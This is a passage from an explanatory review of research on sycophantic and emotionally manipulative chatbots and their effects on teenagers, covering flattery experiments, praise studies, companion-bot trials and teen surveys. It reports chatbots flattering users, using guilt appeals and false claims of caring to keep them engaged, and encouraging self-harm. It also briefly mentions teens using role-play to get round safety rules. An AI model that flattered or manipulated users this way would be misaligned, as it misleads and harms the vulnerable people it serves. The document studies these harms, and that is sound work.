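*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The *Science* paper measured slightly different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of the effect in that paper came from the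 criticism. If so, a chatbot that only avoids taking the girl's side might do little to get her to apologize to Maya. It might have to suggest that she was partly at fault.

### When the flattery continues for weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer, three-week trial in which 1,364 American adults either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral chatbot.

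That difference is small (0.2 standard deviations), and people with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as before. The researchers' analysis suggests that they were less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel nearly as understood as people did. They did not become more conceited, at least by the usual measure of thinking themselves better than average. If the same happens to teenagers, the first sign may be that they find their friends harder work, even though they see them as often as ever. This fits Ha and her colleagues' worry that young people will come to expect constant approval from one another, though the trial did not include anyone under 18.

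The best evidence against alarm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. This narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow, as it should if flattery entrenches people's views. The chatbot was sycophantic, but it also gave people facts and arguments they had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic, the gap shrank less, but it still didn't grow.

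They suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others did, which fits that explanation. This may not apply to the girl and Maya, because the chatbot's only information about what happened comes from the girl, whereas a model can give an investor new information about shares.

The experiments also produced conflicting results on how much flattery people want. Of 500 people who tried all three chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues built, 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Yet participants in the economic experiment found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Flattery also irritates some ChatGPT users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational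 AI* (2026) quotes one who complained that every answer to a programming question opened with praise for the question.

A likely explanation is that people enjoy about as much flattery as current models already give. Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with no special instructions. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the experiment, reports that people liked the validating chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one. If so, companies would have little commercial reason to make models either more or less sycophantic.

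### What praise does to children

Psychologists studied excessive praise long before chatbots began giving it. The Dutch psychologist Eddie Brummelman and his colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2014. They called praise "inflated" if it contained an extra word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". In one study, 114 parents gave their children maths exercises at home. About a quarter of the parents' praise was inflated, and children with low self-esteem received more inflated praise than others, presumably because their parents thought they needed it.

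In another study, 240 children copied a painting by Van Gogh and then received a note from someone they believed was a professional painter. Some notes called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", some called it "beautiful", and some contained no praise. The children then chose what to draw next, knowing that they would learn more from the harder pictures but would probably make mistakes on them. Children with low self-esteem chose easier pictures after inflated praise than after modest praise, while children with high self-esteem chose harder ones. The researchers think that "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that an insecure child fears not meeting again.

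*Parental praise and children's exploration*, a virtual reality experiment, had partly similar results. Children with lower self-esteem explored more after modest praise than after none, but inflated praise did not have this effect. Unexpectedly, modest praise made children with higher self-esteem explore less. The right amount of praise therefore seems to depend on the child, and a chatbot may have only a few typed sentences to judge the child by.

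Brummelman's group also followed 120 Dutch families and found that children whose parents inflated their praise later had lower self-esteem. This is weaker evidence than the drawing experiment, because parents may inflate their praise when they see a child starting to struggle.

The effect of praise may depend on what is praised as well as how strongly. In 1998, Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck reported experiments in which American children of about 10 or 11 solved some puzzles, and the researchers told them either that they must be clever or that they must have worked hard. About two-thirds of the children praised for being clever then preferred tasks that would make them look good to tasks that would teach them something, compared with fewer than one in ten of those praised for effort. When the next puzzles were too hard, the children praised for being clever gave up sooner, enjoyed the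 puzzles less and did worse afterwards.

Many schools adopted the advice to praise effort, but later results are weaker. Yue Li and Timothy Bates repeated the central experiment with more than 600 Chinese children and reported in 2019 that praise for intelligence did not reliably harm their performance. In *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018) gave 103 Chinese 11-year-olds praise for ability, praise for effort or no praise. Earlier studies had found that children praised for ability blame a later failure on a lack of ability, but the children praised for ability in this study tended to blame other things. They also did more "self-handicapping", or preparing an excuse in advance, such as not practising or saying that they were tired.

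Praise for ability may still make some children defensive, as Xing and colleagues' result suggests, but the claim that it worsens their performance is shaky. "You worked hard" can also be flattery if the child didn't. The case against inflated praise for insecure children is somewhat stronger, but it relies heavily on one research group and on children mostly younger than 14, who heard the praise from a parent or a supposed expert. A teenager might take a chatbot's compliments less seriously, or more seriously because she thinks a machine has no reason to be nice. In the *Science* experiments, flattery had more effect on people who considered its source objective.

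### Two replies to an essay

Suppose the 14-year-old has written an essay on why school should start later, and asks a chatbot for its opinion. The essay opens with a vivid paragraph about waiting for the 6:40 bus in the dark. In the middle, the student claims that later starts improve grades but gives no evidence, and the ending repeats the introduction.

The chatbot could reply, "This is extraordinary. You write better than most adults, and your teacher will be amazed. I wouldn't change a word." Or it could reply, "The bus stop paragraph is the best part, because I can picture how hard the early start is for you. The claim about grades needs evidence, and one study would be enough. You could end by returning to the bus stop instead of repeating your introduction."

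The second reply is encouraging, but she can check each part of it against the page and disagree. She also knows what to do next, and may learn that a concrete scene persuades readers better than a general claim. The first reply would have suited any essay, so it gives her nothing to check, and by saying "Don't change a word" the chatbot tells her to stop working.

The flattery may do harm when her teacher gives the essay a middling mark. She could conclude that the teacher is unfair, in which case the flattery has led her to see an honest reader as hostile. Or she could conclude that the chatbot was wrong and that she has no talent, though the bus stop paragraph was good. Either way, she may be less likely to show the teacher her next draft.

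*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* provides some correlational evidence from students. Those who thought their chatbot flattered them more also reported managing their own studying less well, depending more on AI and having less autonomy. Those who thought it challenged them reported the reverse. Flattery could have caused these differences, but students who want a chatbot to do their thinking may choose a flattering one or ask it questions that invite agreement.

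### Encouragement for someone ready to give up

Now suppose the girl has had three bad marks in a row and writes, "I'm useless at this. I'm going to stop writing." Accurate criticism might make things worse. A defender of warm chatbots could argue that a little exaggeration would do less harm than letting her give up, and that she may have nobody else to encourage her. People often exaggerate for this reason, and it would be strange to call a kind aunt manipulative for saying a so-so poem is lovely.

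The research on children supports part of this reply. Modest praise did help the less confident ones to explore, but exaggerated praise failed with the children who seemed to need it most. A chatbot can also praise every draft every evening, whereas the aunt praises one poem at Christmas. It is likely to flatter insecure users most if they rate flattery most highly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* warns that people who lack support and long to feel valued are vulnerable to becoming too attached to ChatGPT's validation. Experiments on ordinary volunteers cannot show how often that happens. Studies of the chat logs of people who came to harm would be a better source of evidence.

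The chatbot can help the girl without exaggerating, because it can offer sympathy without praising her essays. "Three bad marks in a row would get anyone down" can be as warm as she needs, since it isn't a judgment of her writing. Praise such as "Your bus stop paragraph made me see the street" helps only if the paragraph is good. If nothing in the essay is good yet, the chatbot can point out something she did, such as rewriting the opening twice, and suggest one small improvement she could manage tonight.

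Praise is helpful when it depends on the work and harmful when a student would have received it whatever they wrote. A company could check which kind its chatbot gives without deciding how much praise an essay deserves. It could give the chatbot a strong and a weak version of the same essay and see whether the praise changes. It could also submit one essay twice, once as a confident user and once as a user who sounds upset, and see whether the assessment stays the same while the tone softens. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did something similar in 2023 and found that chatbots judged the same argument more favourably when users said they liked it. New York's new law restricts flattery of minors, and its regulators could use comparisons like these to measure it.

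## Whether young people are easier to steer

Most of the experiments described so far tested adults. If young people are easier to influence, those experiments understate what guilt appeals and flattery do to a 14-year-old.

Developmental psychology gives several reasons to expect young people to be more susceptible to manipulation than adults. Most of the research behind these reasons is not about chatbots, and some of it applies to 7-year-olds but hardly to 17-year-olds.

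### Approval and rejection

Teenagers tend to care a lot about approval, which a chatbot can easily imitate. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) used Instagram likes to test whether teenagers react to approval more strongly than adults. It compared 7,718 users estimated to be 13 to 19 years old with 8,895 estimated to be 30 to 39. Its model assumes that people post again sooner when a post gets more likes than they expected, and later when it gets fewer.

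The teenagers adjusted their timing 44% more strongly on average. But people within each age group varied so much that the difference came to only 0.08 standard deviations. A randomly chosen teenager would be more sensitive than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 194 people, who posted memes and received about 30 likes for each, then far fewer. When the likes dropped, the mood of participants aged 16 to 20 fell about twice as much as that of participants aged 30 to 40. But the drop affected both groups' posting speed about equally, so there was no sign that the younger participants acted on the loss of approval more than the older ones did.

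A companion chatbot that turns cold when a girl says goodnight might therefore upset her more than it would her mother. She might also stop using it sooner, because in the Instagram model the most sensitive users lose interest fastest when the likes stop. No one in these studies was younger than 13, and the studies tested approval from people, which may matter more to a teenager than approval from software.

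### Self-control

Going to bed at 11:15 means giving up something enjoyable now for the sake of tomorrow. Psychologists call the skills this takes, such as planning and suppressing impulses, "executive function". *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 tasks. In one task, people had to look away from a light that suddenly appeared.

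Performance improved quickly between the ages of 10 and 15, with accuracy rising by about 0.14 standard deviations a year. It improved more slowly from 15 to 18 and levelled off between 18 and 20. A 17-year-old is therefore close to an adult, while a 13-year-old still has a good deal of developing to do. This supports Ambrose's suggestion that the oldest teenagers may need little more protection than adults.

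But these tasks measure self-control when little is at stake. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge* (van Reijmersdal and van Dam, 2020) describes research suggesting that the emotional parts of the brain develop faster than the parts that support reasoning, and can override them, especially in early adolescence. If so, a 13-year-old who does well on a laboratory task might still find it hard to leave a character that begs her to stay.

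### Recognizing an attempt to persuade

People can resist persuasion more easily if they know that someone is trying to persuade them. Most research on how children learn this concerns advertising. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 articles and found that few children understood that advertisements are meant to change their attitudes. In a Belgian study, 1% of 7-to-9-year-olds and 12% of 10-to-12-year-olds understood this, compared with 40% of 11-to-12-year-olds in an Australian study. The gap is probably due more to differences in the studies' questions than to differences between the children.

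There is less evidence on teenagers, and it is inconsistent. One study in the review found that recognition of advertising improved steadily between the ages of 9 and 15. In another, by van Reijmersdal and van Dam, 12-to-14-year-olds were better than 15-to-16-year-olds at spotting a sponsored video that had no label.

Advertising labels helped younger and older teenagers differently. Van Reijmersdal and van Dam showed 406 Dutch teenagers a YouTube video sponsored by a soft drink company. A notice that the video contained advertising was enough to make the older group use what they knew about persuasion, and they thought less of the brand and the YouTuber as a result. The younger group needed the notice to explain the advertiser's intention as well. Neither group became less inclined to buy the drink. *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy* reports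 a similar result for 15-to-18-year-olds, who recognized advertising more often when it was labelled but wanted the product just as much.

Understanding may therefore protect young people less than one would hope. Packer and colleagues concluded that it did not protect them from advertising's effect on their attitudes, though a couple of the studies they reviewed found that it did.

Knowing a chatbot's motive may be more useful than knowing that it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed public policy with a chatbot. Telling them beforehand that it intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Labelling it as an AI could add very little, since 98% of the people who saw no label already knew. Even so, about a fifth of those who saw the notice about persuasion could not correctly recall it afterwards.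 If 13-year-olds treat chatbots as they treat influencers, they would need a notice that states the motive, for instance that the company earns more when they stay longer.

### Believing that a machine has feelings

A guilt appeal should work better on someone who believes the chatbot can suffer. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) introduced 37 American children aged 6 to 10 to a "SmartBot" that wrote stories and made pictures. Almost all said it was not alive, but about half said it could think for itself, and eight said it had feelings.

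Older children were no less likely than younger ones to attribute human qualities to the SmartBot, though a modest trend could easily go undetected among only 37 children. The researchers also tested 49 adults but report only how well they could tell AI-made texts and pictures from human ones. The adults were right 59% of the time and the children 49%, when guessing would give 50%. Without adults' answers about feelings, we can't tell whether eight of the 37 children is a lot. Some adults believe something similar, including one of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed.

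### Giving in to robots

The most direct comparison of children with adults used robots. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants had the easy task of saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. But three others at the table answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

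In some sessions the other three were people working for the researchers, and in others they were small humanoid robots. Adults made more mistakes with the people than they did alone, but not with the robots. Children aged 7 to 9 made more mistakes with the robots than they did alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Each round had two wrong options, so wrong answers from careless guessing would have matched the robots' about half the time.

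This is good evidence that machines can put social pressure on young children, but weaker evidence that children are more susceptible than adults. Only 22 children and 20 adults sat with the robots, and the researchers analysed the two age groups as separate experiments. No children did the task with human companions, so the robots' influence might be much weaker than classmates' influence. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots into their school. Adults may not have taken the robots seriously because the robots were only 58 centimetres tall. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* notes that other researchers have found adults conforming to robots.

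Teenagers may fall somewhere in between. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a talking robot. All had found evidence for the right answer before the robot proposed a wrong one. Three agreed with the robot at once, 11 agreed after a debate, and eight did not agree.

Fourteen out of 22 is a striking result, but no adults took part, and no human tutor made the same mistake for comparison. The robot also argued in neutral language, and the researchers deliberately avoided other kinds of pressure, so the students were giving way to bad reasons rather than to guilt or flattery. A student who can't find the flaw in an argument wouldn't necessarily give in to emotional pressure from a robot.

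### A chatbot that cares and one that says it can't

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how young people respond when a chatbot uses a relational style, meaning language that expresses feeling and commitment. They registered the study plan in advance and recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, in which a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

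The relational chatbot wrote, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other, which the researchers call transparent, wrote, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". The two responses were almost the same length, and both encouraged the student to talk to the group. The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational style | Transparent style | Difference |
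|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two styles "similarly helpful". If so, a chatbot could stop talking like a friend without seeming less useful. But the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, and they count the gap in trust as a real difference.

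Their conclusion rests on a test that adjusted for traits such as age and gender and gave a p-value of 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05. That result doesn't show that the two ratings are equivalent, which would take a different kind of test. The published averages and standard deviations also imply that a simple comparison of each adolescent's two ratings would have given a p-value of at most about 0.002. The adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, so dropping that style may make the chatbot seem less helpful to them.

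Excluding those who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure, 67% of the adolescents chose the relational style, 14% chose the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53% of them also chose the relational style.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. They also had worse relationships with other young people than those who liked both. Kim and colleagues describe the adolescents who preferred the relational style as socially and emotionally vulnerable. That may be too strong, because their anxiety score was 51.3 on a scale where 50 is average for their age. The group that preferred the transparent style, which had only about 35 members, was less anxious than average, at 44.9.

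The experiment also can't show which words made the difference, because the relational chatbot claimed to care but also praised the student as "super brave" and asked whether they wanted to talk. A third version could have been warm without claiming feelings, for instance by saying it sounded like a miserable afternoon. If adolescents liked that version as much as the relational one, designers could keep the warm tone without the false claims.

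The adolescents read these conversations but didn't take part in them. Someone who likes a friendly transcript for a few minutes might find the same friendliness cloying after a month, or might come to depend on it. Liking warmth is also not evidence of manipulation. When a chatbot says "I care", that is probably false, and a chatbot could exploit a teenager's belief in it, but the chatbot in the transcript used the teenager's trust to send her back to her classmates. Kim and colleagues found that a few sentences can make a chatbot seem closer and more human to 11-to-15-year-olds, which would be useful to a company whether it meant to help them or keep them online.

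### What teenagers report

In a 2026 study of a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, about 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot. The study asked about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction, and 47.1% of teenagers reported at least one. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin conducted the study, which Florida Atlantic University summarizes in *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*.

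The university describes the 47.1% as a share of users in one place and as a share of all the teenagers surveyed in another. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users, who were 60% of the sample. If that is correct, about 28% of all American teenagers have had at least one of these experiences, and about 14% have felt manipulated or pressured.

The definition of harm is broad and covers what a chatbot did, whether or not anything bad followed. The most common experience, which 32% reported, was a request for personal information that made them uncomfortable. Other experiences were much more serious, and between 13% and 15% reported messages that encouraged self-harm or suicide. A single total that combines the two is a poor measure of how badly these teenagers were affected.

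Thirteen-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers did. These included pressure to reveal secrets and encouragement of risky behaviour, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The survey measured what teenagers encountered, not how they responded, so it doesn't establish whether the younger ones are easier to steer. They may be, but they may also use different apps or take a character's dark storyline more literally. Gallagher points out that some teenagers set up role-play to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and they may then have reported the results.

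Self-reports are a particularly unreliable measure of manipulation, because people may not notice when it succeeds. Answers from 13-year-olds could understate the problem if they are worse at recognizing persuasion, or overstate it if they are quicker to call an odd reply manipulative. Boys and heterosexual teenagers also reported more harm than others, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. This makes it harder to attribute the age difference to immaturity alone.

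*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a national survey that also included young adults, found that older respondents were considerably more likely than 12-to-14-year-olds to ask chatbots for mental health advice. A 13-year-old might be easier to influence in any one conversation, but is less likely than a 19-year-old to have conversations like these, where influence matters.

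### Evidence that adults are vulnerable too

Adults can be steered too, so they are not a safe standard for judging teenagers. The people who stayed longer in the farewell experiments were adults, as were Chen and Hiniker's interviewees and some of the people in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

Such cases show that turning 18 does not make someone immune, but they can't show whether a younger person would have fared worse. Counting lawsuits wouldn't help much, because parents may be more likely to sue over a child than over a grown son or daughter, and reporters may be more likely to cover a child's case.

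None of the studies described here compared the effects of the same manipulative chatbot on teenagers and adults. The evidence that young people are easier to steer is strongest for children under 10, who conform to robots and seldom understand what advertising is for. For 13-year-olds, the evidence is mostly differences in self-control and knowledge of persuasion, which should matter but which nobody has linked to chatbots. For 17-year-olds, the evidence is weak, except that they react more strongly to losing approval.

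### The comparison that would decide it

To test whether teenagers are easier to manipulate than adults, a study needs to compare a pushy chatbot with one that replies plainly, within each age group. Otherwise, teenagers might stay longer with the pushy chatbot only because they chat longer with any chatbot. The study also needs a chatbot that gives good reasons, because being easy to persuade is different from being easy to manipulate, and a 13-year-old who changes her mind after a sound explanation may just have had more to learn.

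Researchers could ask 13-year-olds, 17-year-olds and 30-year-olds to choose between two harmless puzzles. A chatbot would then either say nothing about the choice, give a good reason to switch, or say how disappointed it would be if they didn't switch. If the 13-year-olds switched more often than the adults when the chatbot expressed disappointment, but about as often when it gave a good reason, that would be direct evidence that they are easier to manipulate. If the 17-year-olds behaved like the adults, greater susceptibility would be a poor argument for setting the age limit at 18.

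Such a study would need many participants. Suppose guilt moved adults by 0.43 standard deviations, as it did for messages in the Jessie experiment, and moved 13-year-olds 50% more. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 680 people in each of the nine groups, or about 6,100 in total. A smaller study would often miss it, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

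A short test could also mislead about everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single openly persuasive conversation shifted people's views on a basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert persuasion, in which a chatbot argued against their position whenever the subject came up naturally, shifted their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. The puzzle experiment would therefore need a longer companion study in which teenagers and adults used the same chatbot however they liked for several weeks.

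Existing data may answer part of this question. The parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment also rated both chatbots for closeness, trust and human-likeness, but the published analysis covers only the adolescents' ratings. Comparing the two sets would show whether "I care" makes a chatbot seem more human to adolescents than it does to their parents.

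## Whether chatbot use leads to dependence and harm

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for comfort or company, finding it hard to cut back, and losing sleep, schoolwork or time with people as a result. Teenagers' accounts leave little doubt that this happens to some of them. It is much less clear how often it happens, and whether chatbots cause it or attract people who were already struggling. The best evidence comes from two- to four-week trials, all with adults.

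### How dependence could build

Suppose the 14-year-old first opens the chatbot because she is upset about Maya. It answers at once and takes her side, and she feels better. People tend to repeat whatever ends an unpleasant feeling, so she opens it again after a bad mark, and eventually on evenings when nothing in particular is wrong.

She confides more as she keeps talking to the chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that users don't worry about annoying a chatbot or being judged by it, which encourages them to disclose more and strengthens the relationship. If the app remembers what she typed, she also doesn't have to explain about Maya from the beginning, as she would to a school counsellor. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's chats with companions, describes a user who talked several times to a character called Psychologist about a girl he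 liked, and then kept going back for guidance. Another user in the study was sad to be confiding in an AI but felt there was nobody else to tell.

If the girl would otherwise have spent her chatbot time with friends, she misses practice in dealing with people, which is the loss Ha and her colleagues worry about. Friends then seem like harder work, which gives her another reason to prefer the chatbot. By this stage, if she stopped using it, her original distress would return and she would also lose something that feels like a friend.

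Praise and agreement would strengthen the relief early in this process and later make her less willing to make up with Maya. False urgency would lengthen each session. Fear appeals would do most to keep her away from other people, and guilt appeals would matter most when she tried to cut down. But the process could happen without any of these tactics, or stop at any point. The relief might calm her enough to ring Maya, and the hours she spent with the chatbot might replace time she would have spent watching videos alone.

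### Telling dependence from heavy use

Dependence on a chatbot differs from heavy use. A girl who uses one for 40 minutes a night might be dependent if she has tried to stop three times and can't sleep when the app is down, whereas a girl who spends two hours a night writing a fantasy story with a character is only a heavy user if she drops it without trouble in exam week. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by paediatric researchers (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), lists the signs of dependence as loss of control, distress, trouble functioning, and continued use despite bad consequences. Researchers therefore have to ask users about failed attempts to cut down, what the chatbot has replaced, and how they feel during a break.

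Many questionnaires measure dependence on chatbots poorly. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers often adapt scales designed for smartphone or internet addiction, and some of the newer scales may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance. A student who panics because ChatGPT is down the night before an essay is due could score highly on such a scale without feeling any attachment to the chatbot.

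### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

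The first version of the paper reported that voice had some advantages over text, but that these advantages faded with heavy use. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of their assigned group, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether four weeks without one would have been better.

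The most informative trial on attachment is a British one, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute. They made five versions of one model, which differed in how inclined they were to seek a relationship with the user, by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations or subtracting it. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one version each, for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned some people to talk about personal matters and others to talk about politics.

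| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | no difference |
| Loneliness and social connection after the month | no clear difference |

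Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people with an addiction may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The friendly versions of the model started 11 points ahead of the cold ones on how engaging they were, but this lead fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. When the study ended, 44% chose to say goodbye to the model, though this took extra time. Based on the published odds ratio, roughly 28% did so in a separate study where people had talked to it only once.

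The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their wanting rose while their liking fell. Chance alone could produce a similar figure, because sorting people by whether two trends go up or down makes four groups, and random variation could put about a quarter of people in each. Comparing the randomly assigned versions gives better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the friendly version was combined with personal topics, there was about one more for every 11 people. The trial did not test whether anyone had trouble stopping, so none of this amounts to dependence as defined here.

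Giving the model access to earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, so memory may matter less than the account of the girl's evenings suggests, at least over a month. Attachment was strongest to a moderately friendly version. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became friendlier each year. The median 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral version to the one that produced the most attachment.

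Everyone in the month-long British trial also talked to a chatbot, so the trial could not detect any harm common to all the versions. In a much larger French trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and somewhat more depressed than the second. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and those who talked to chatbots enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

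This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot can do harm by displacing contact with other people. It doesn't show that the harm is large, because a trial of that size can detect an average change as small as about 0.05 standard deviations. The participants also knew which group they were in. Instructions to discuss their personal lives every day may themselves have made people dwell on their troubles, and Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong rumination or reinforce grievances. Writing about grievances in a diary every night for a month might also lead someone to go out less.

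A Canadian trial did compare a chatbot with a journal, and its participants were the closest in age to teenagers. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot worked no better than the journal.

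A smaller American trial, Guingrich and Graziano's (2025) *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no overall effect. It assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. A trial that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, far bigger than any effect on wellbeing in the British trial. People who saw Replika as more human did report that it influenced their relationships with family and friends more, though that influence could be good or bad.

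*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the trial's most surprising result, from a follow-up four weeks later, which found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. Ordinary adults who try a companion because a researcher pays them apparently don't get hooked easily. A teenager who seeks one out late at night may respond differently.

### When a chatbot's company helps

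Chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and a different group of co-authors had adults spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants reported how lonely they felt before and after. The chatbot was an earlier version of Jessie, the companion from the farewell experiments, and the researchers had programmed it to be caring and friendly. It reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did and more than YouTube did, according to a summary of the paper, under the same title, by Sasin, a Thai business school. Participants had expected the chatbot to help little.

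The researchers attribute much of the effect to feeling heard, meaning that users thought the chatbot had paid attention to them and understood them. This is plausible and matches the friendly versions' ten-point advantage on feeling understood in the British trial. But as in the farewell experiments, the evidence for this explanation is partly correlational, and people whose loneliness had already eased may have judged the conversation more favorably.

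The longest of these studies found that the benefit reappeared over a week, but that is too short to show whether users came to need the chatbot or saw less of their friends. The other person in the 15-minute experiment was also a stranger. A kind stranger and a kind chatbot may be about equally good company for that long, but over two weeks, as in the Canadian trial, a stranger at the same university can become a friend.

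The results of the short and long studies are therefore compatible. In the British trial, people's mood improved more after talking to a friendly version than after talking to a cold one, but the advantage shrank over the month and made no lasting difference to their emotional health. An evening's relief still helps a girl who has had a horrible day. It is also the first step towards dependence, so evidence that chatbots comfort people isn't enough to show whether chatbots are good for them.

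Some benefits may last longer. PsyPost reports a study in which loneliness fell more among students who used Replika than in a comparison group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced the symptoms of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. The chatbot's aims and supervision were very different from those of a companion app, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. But the trial shows that regular emotional conversations with a machine need not make people worse.

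In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of about 1,000 student users of Replika. About 3% said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. No comparison group can show what would have happened to those 30 or so students without the chatbot, just as no transcript can show what would have happened to Adam Raine. It would be inconsistent to take the lawsuits seriously as a sign of danger and ignore these reports.

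### Why lonely users prove little

About 90% of the students in the Replika survey were lonely, a much higher share than among students in general. Lonely people have more reason to download an app that offers company, so this difference is not good evidence that Replika made them lonely.

This can be misleading. In an invented group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers and a tenth of the others talk to a companion chatbot every night, and the chatbot has no effect on any of them.

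| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
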